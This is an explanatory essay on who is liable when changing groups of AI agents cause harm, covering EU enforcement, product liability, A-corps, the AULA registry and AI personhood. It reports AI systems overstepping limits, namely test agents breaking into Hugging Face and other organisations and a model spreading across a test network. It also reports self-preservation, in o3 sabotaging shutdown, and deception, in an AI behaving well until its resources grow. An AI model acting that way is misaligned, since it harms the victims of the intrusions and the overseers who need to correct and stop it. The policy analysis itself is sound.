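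The first inquiries concern agents that left test environments. On 9 October, the Commission held a special meeting of its AI scientific panel to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the panel that requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI was under scrutiny for the July attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic for a model that broke into three organisations during testing. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

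By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Does research put the tests out of reach?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a system or model before it is on the market or in service, under Article 2(8). Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that these exemptions cover the tests. In OpenAI's case, that argument is strongest for the unreleased research model that most of the agents in the attack ran on.

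One reply is that the other agents ran on a public model, so it is hard to describe all the testing as pre-release.

The weakest reply is that the exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Hugging Face's servers were real, but OpenAI had not planned to test anything there, and the Act's definition of such testing describes a deliberate trial. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, written about healthcare, notes that the Act does not define real-world conditions in general terms.

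The third concerns the company's duties, whatever the status of the test. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing the models as well as from selling them. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems the most promising route for the Commission, though OpenAI could answer that a prototype is not yet a model under the Act, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research before release. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned that the exemptions often fit actual research practice poorly.

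The timing is also a problem, because the attack took place in July, when the model duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A case about how OpenAI has managed its risks since August would avoid this problem but would be less directly about the attack.

None of these arguments depends on which instance broke in. If the Commission can show that a company's risk management was inadequate, it can act against the company even if every agent has stopped running and no single agent caused the harm.

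### An injured person who cannot say which agent erred

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, can help victims get compensation, which a fine does not provide. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to older ones. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that its maker was careless.

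Suppose the pump weighs 400 kg, but somewhere between the six agents the figure becomes 40 kg. So the site has no crane ready, the pump falls during unloading, and a passer-by breaks a leg. The passer-by cannot tell which agent got the weight wrong.

They would not need to identify the agent. They would have to show that a product was defective and caused the injury, and the likely products are the software company's agent system and the haulier's. Three rules make this easier:

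- Once the claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds (Article 9). If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that its product was defective (Article 10(2)).
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows that what is presumed is likely (Article 10(4)). The company can try to disprove it.
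- If both companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can recover the full amount from either (Article 12).

These rules work well when the evidence points to one product or to both, but less well when it shows only that one of the two systems changed the weight, with an equal chance for each. The directive does not define how probable "likely" is, so a court might find 50% too low and reject the claims against both companies, even though one of their products must have caused the accident. National rules on uncertain causes might then help, but they differ between countries.

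Missing logs create a similar problem. A company can disclose only what it still has, and courts will have to decide whether routine deletion after 30 days counts as a failure to disclose. The high-risk duty to keep logs for six months would not apply, because an ordinary delivery is not high-risk.

The repair firm would not be liable under the directive merely for using the agent, though the passer-by could still sue the firm for negligence under national law. The firm also could not use the directive to recover unpaid customs duty or a fine for the false form, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data.

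## Proposals to give a changing group of agents a lasting legal identity

Someone injured by a faulty product in the EU can sue without knowing which agent made the mistake, because a company is liable for each product. This right is less useful if nobody can find the company or it has no money, and making the company pay may not change how its agents behave. Some legal scholars therefore want the law to treat a group of agents as one unit that outlasts its members.

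### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case, set in 2030, in which a user lets Claude speed up a slow home network. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small models are no longer running, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection.

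Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, ask how many AI actors there are in this story. The 18 Claude instances could count as one agent because they began as identical copies, or as 18 because each had its own task and memory. Counting models doesn't work either, since models from several companies worked together. An agent may also get a new model, instructions and memories, one after another, until nothing of the original is left.

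The law could try to identify AI in two ways. Thin identity, a term used by Arbel and colleagues, links each action to a responsible person, much as banks must establish who their customers are. China's agent register is meant to do this. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that a court can penalise the unit that caused the harm.

They argue that the law needs both, because owners can't check every decision their agents make. If a Walmart employee murdered people, it would be absurd if the law could punish only Walmart, since the employee was best placed to prevent the crime. But a penalty works only if it falls on something that shares the wrongdoer's goals. If courts always punish Anna for what her twin Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If both twins are content as long as either of them succeeds,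 the courts have to punish both.

OpenAI's test agents came close to the second case when they sought volunteers to sacrifice for the group. Penalizing one of those volunteers would hardly have deterred the rest.

These proposals assume that agents respond to legal penalties. Arbel and colleagues claim only that agents adjust to costs and obstacles as they pursue a goal, not that they are conscious or feel fear. Their online simulation lets readers change the legal incentives and see how language models react. The simulation is weak evidence that an agent with one minute to file a customs form would consider the risk of a lawsuit.

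### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own and AI agents run. Their case for it rests on five premises:

1. An A-corp is a legal person. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and it continues to exist after every agent in it has been replaced.
2. Identifiable people own it. They disclose their ownership when they set it up, and a later sale takes effect only once it is on the public record.
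3. It acts through cryptographic keys. An agent with the master key can do anything the A-corp may lawfully do, and can give other agents tokens with narrower powers. Whatever an agent does with a valid key or token counts as the A-corp's own act.
4. Agents need resources to pursue their goals, especially computing power, and they hold those resources through the A-corp. A court that takes its money therefore makes their goals harder to reach.
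5. The agent with the master key will give broad powers only to agents that share its goals. A-corps that choose badly will lose their assets and fail, so those that survive will behave like a single agent.

The first three premises provide thin identity, and the last two provide thick identity. Agents with money at stake have to sort themselves by their goals, so nobody has to look inside a model to find out what its goals are.

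In the pump delivery, the repair firm's four agents would act for one A-corp and the haulier's two for another. The false customs form would carry a token from the haulier's A-corp. Three weeks later, the customs officer could look up that A-corp's owners and claim the unpaid duty from its assets, even though both of the haulier's agents had ended. Nobody would need to decide whether the customs sub-agent was an agent in its own right, and the A-corp could not escape liability by blaming the sub-agent.

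The officer would still not know whose mistake it was, because the unclear wording may have come from the repair firm's transport sub-agent. The two A-corps could sue each other over the cost, but a court would need the agents' messages to decide. There would be two possible defendants, the same number as now. An A-corp would be more useful if the haulier were hard to find, or if the haulier wanted to let its agents spend a fixed sum without risking the rest of its business.

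### Empty shells

The limited liability that Arbel and colleagues would give owners is also the main danger. Owners could lose what they had put into an A-corp but usually not their other assets, so they could set up many A-corps with almost nothing in them. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime.

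Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each A-corp costs money, and point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Businesses could refuse to deal with an A-corp that was too poor to pay for damage. Courts can also "pierce the veil", making owners pay personally, if a company has too little capital or if its owners mix its money with their own or use it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily with A-corps.

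Whether the cost deters anyone depends on its size. Suppose that an owner saves *g* with each false customs form and withdraws the money at once. Customs detects a false form with probability *p* and then takes the A-corp's entire capital, *K*, and the owner pays *r* to register a new one. If the courts cannot reach the owner's other assets, cheating pays as long as

*g* > *p*(*K* + *r*).

If the saving is €300 and customs detects one false form in 20, *K* + *r* must be at least €6,000 to remove the profit. A larger fine would make no difference, because the A-corp could not pay it. Arbel and colleagues do not propose a minimum amount of capital, so deterrence would depend heavily on how often courts pierced the corporate veil.

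The owner could be a sham as well. In the design fiction by Hu and Fangting, the agent that hires human stand-ins also names an organisation with no members as its governing body. Regulators respond to fraud with stricter identity checks, but each new check makes a false identity more valuable. A register of A-corps would also depend on the owners being who they say they are.

### Agents outside any A-corp

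Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. The victim of an accident never chose to deal with the agent that caused it. Some agents will lie about who they represent, some customers want anonymity, and some businesses would rather not ask. They argue that the law should eventually require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. A lighter version might cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

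This could work well for trade, where the other party can ask for a credential before agreeing to anything, but it does much less about break-ins. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly with credentials they had found, and Hugging Face never agreed to deal with them. Under the third premise, an act without the A-corp's key is not the A-corp's act, so a victim like Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary law. The rule is also harsh on an A-corp whose credentials are stolen. If a thief copied the purchasing sub-agent's token and ordered ten pumps, the order would count as the A-corp's.

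### Will agents sort themselves?

The last two premises are the least secure, especially for temporary agents. The customs sub-agent ran for one minute and had a reason to protect the A-corp's money only if its goals extended beyond its own task. Arbel and colleagues can answer that the agent with the master key is the one that matters, and that A-corps with careless managers will run out of money.

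But competition rewards A-corps that keep their money, whether or not they obey the law. If customs rarely checks forms, an A-corp that files false ones will do better than an honest competitor. The human owner may also weaken the incentive by taking out the profits and closing the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an owner might prefer to let successful agents spend some of the assets on their own goals, though an owner such as a haulier may not want to.

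There is also little evidence that agents can tell which other agents share their goals. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", and models that already resisted did so more when told that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. Even if they do, this doesn't show that they can choose trustworthy partners, and OpenAI has said that its own agents are not very discerning about whom they work with.

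A patient AI with harmful goals might also behave well until its A-corp was rich enough to be dangerous. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending the legal order they trade under. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the assets visible, but it assumes that courts could still enforce a seizure.

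### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November. AULA registers each agent, links it to an existing person or company instead of creating a new legal person, and checks the agent's actions against legal documents that software can read.

They call an agent that another agent creates a "replicant", whether it is an exact copy or a sub-agent with a different job. A "collection" is an agent together with all the agents whose authority derives from it. The repair firm's orchestrator and its three sub-agents would be one collection, and the haulier's agents would be another, because their authority comes from the haulier.

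The repair firm would first register its orchestrator and sign a mandate stating what the orchestrator may do, including how many replicants it may create and for what purpose. Before acting, each replicant would get its own entry in the register, under its creator's. Its credential could not give it more authority than its creator had. A master mandate would limit the collection as a whole, for example by capping its total spending and how often its members may ask a person for a decision. An agent could not approve a request from a replicant it had created.

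Blycha and colleagues propose software called a legal interlock, which would check each legally significant act before it happens. It would compare the act with the agent's mandate and any contract between the two companies, then allow it, deny it, refer it to a person or forward it to the system that holds the current legal records. It would also record the agent, the version of the rules that applied and the verdict. This record would remain even if the agent ran for only thirty seconds, so Blycha and colleagues conclude that an ephemeral sub-agent "cannot operate as a liability shield".

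This gives an investigator more detail than an A-corp would, but it takes more work. The repair firm could register an A-corp once, whereas under AULA its 40 deliveries a day would require 120 new entries a day for its sub-agents alone. Software could create them automatically, but Blycha and colleagues have not yet established what this would cost.

The interlock could have stopped the false customs form if the two companies had agreed that the form must match the order. It could then have compared "new" with "returning from repair" and blocked the filing. Without such a term, it would probably have allowed the form. Blycha and colleagues accept that badly drafted documents could do more harm than good.

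### Withdrawing authority

AULA proposes a more ambitious form of cancellation than current token standards offer. If the manager called off the delivery in minute 5, the firm could revoke the orchestrator's authority, which would invalidate every credential derived from it. Other companies' interlocks would then refuse the firm's agents. A company that had not yet received notice of the revocation could keep accepting a credential until it expired, so the expiry time sets the maximum delay.

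The haulier's customs sub-agent could still file the form in minute 7, because its authority did not come from the repair firm. The two companies would need a contract term saying that cancelling the booking also stops the filing.

Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised may still be bound by the agent's dealings after revoking its authority, if the other party acts in good faith and has not heard of the revocation. AULA would shorten the delay between revocation and notice by notifying the other company's software. It would also record when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so that a court could see what happened in between.

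Like A-corps, AULA has little control over agents that never register. Blycha and colleagues cite an October study in which Anthropic made breaking into other machines trivially easy, and a freely available model spread to all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. AULA would not prevent this, but registered companies would refuse to trade with the copies, making it harder for them to get money and computing power. A sub-agent started through software that doesn't support AULA would also lack a valid credential, even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

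So far AULA is mainly a design. Blycha and colleagues have not yet written the detailed specification of the protocol that would let companies check each other's agents. They are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare AULA with current controls, but have not reported results. The closest test they cite comes from researchers at Flinders University, who put rule-checking software around four models that answered questions about public services. The software improved all four across about 12,600 scored responses, but the researchers do not recommend it for agents that act on their own. Blycha and colleagues invite governments and companies to discuss building AULA with them in confidence, so they may benefit if it is adopted.

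### Is it enough to hold people and companies liable?

A simpler alternative to both proposals is to make the user, the company that deployed the agent or the developer pay. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Courts can do this without determining how many agents were involved. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and it did not have to establish which instance of the chatbot had made them.

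The pump delivery fits this approach well. The haulier filed the form under its own account and will probably still exist in three weeks. If it had to pay for every false form, it would have a reason to test its agents and keep its logs.

Arbel and colleagues reply that liability cannot deter an owner who had no practical way to prevent the harm, and may be unfair. That is true of a single mistake, but the owner still chooses which agent to use and what to use it for. A haulier that had to pay for every mistake might buy a better agent or have a person check customs forms, even if it could not have predicted this particular error.

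Blycha and colleagues identify two more serious gaps. A company may say that it neither ordered nor foresaw what its agent did, or there may be no company to find. They cite legal scholar Noam Kolt, who points out that a principal's liability can depend on how much control it had, which may encourage companies to control their agents less. Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. Strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, would remove the defense that nobody foresaw the harm. It would not help a victim who cannot find the owner, and Blycha and colleagues warn that it could discourage companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

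A California lawsuit will test how far existing law reaches developers. On 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about safety. Because OpenAI ran the agents itself, the state can identify a defendant without an A-corp. A new legal identity would matter more if nobody could trace the owner of the agents behind the same attack.

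### Making the AI itself a legal person

An A-corp is a legal person like any other company, and people own it. A more radical option would let an AI with no human owner own property and owe debts. Arbel and colleagues note that the European Parliament raised the idea of liability for "electronic persons" in 2017.

Personhood would not by itself solve the counting problem. If each instance were a person, the customs sub-agent would have been a person for a minute, leaving no money and nobody to sue. If each model were a person, a single defendant might be liable for both the repair firm's agents and the haulier's. If the group were the person, the law would need rules about who belonged to it and what it owned, which would recreate much of the A-corp.

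Personhood could also help people avoid responsibility, since an owner might leave the AI to pay. Hu and Fangting argue that personhood would formally accept an agent's independence from its owner instead of preventing it. Under AULA, an agent that acted only for itself could not register, and one that lost its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired. Blycha and colleagues say their system could attach duties to an AI if the law ever recognised one as a person, but they leave that decision to lawmakers.

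### What each option would need

| Option | New law | New infrastructure | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people and companies pay | None in many cases; new rules for strict liability or for sharing liability | Reliable logs | Tribunals and courts already hear such cases |
| A-corps | A law creating them, and later duties to register and to check | A public register of owners and keys | Related laws in Wyoming and Tennessee |
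| AULA | None for a private version; new powers to make registration compulsory or extend national digital identity to agents | A register, interlocks and contracts that software can read | Simulations without published results |
| Personhood for an AI | A law defining which AI is a person and what it owes | A way to identify it and hold its assets | The European Parliament's 2017 suggestion |

The Wyoming and Tennessee laws recognise organisations that members govern through software on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues consider them the nearest precedent for A-corps, though A-corps would probably avoid blockchains, which are designed for anonymity and independence from government. The laws show that legislators will accept software in place of human managers, but not that an AI manager would respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

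Companies can refuse agents they can't identify without waiting for legislation. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there is no agreed way to verify an agent, establish what the customer authorised or decide who is liable if something goes wrong. A bank can ban agents by itself, but to let registered agents in, it would need a register that other companies also used and trusted.
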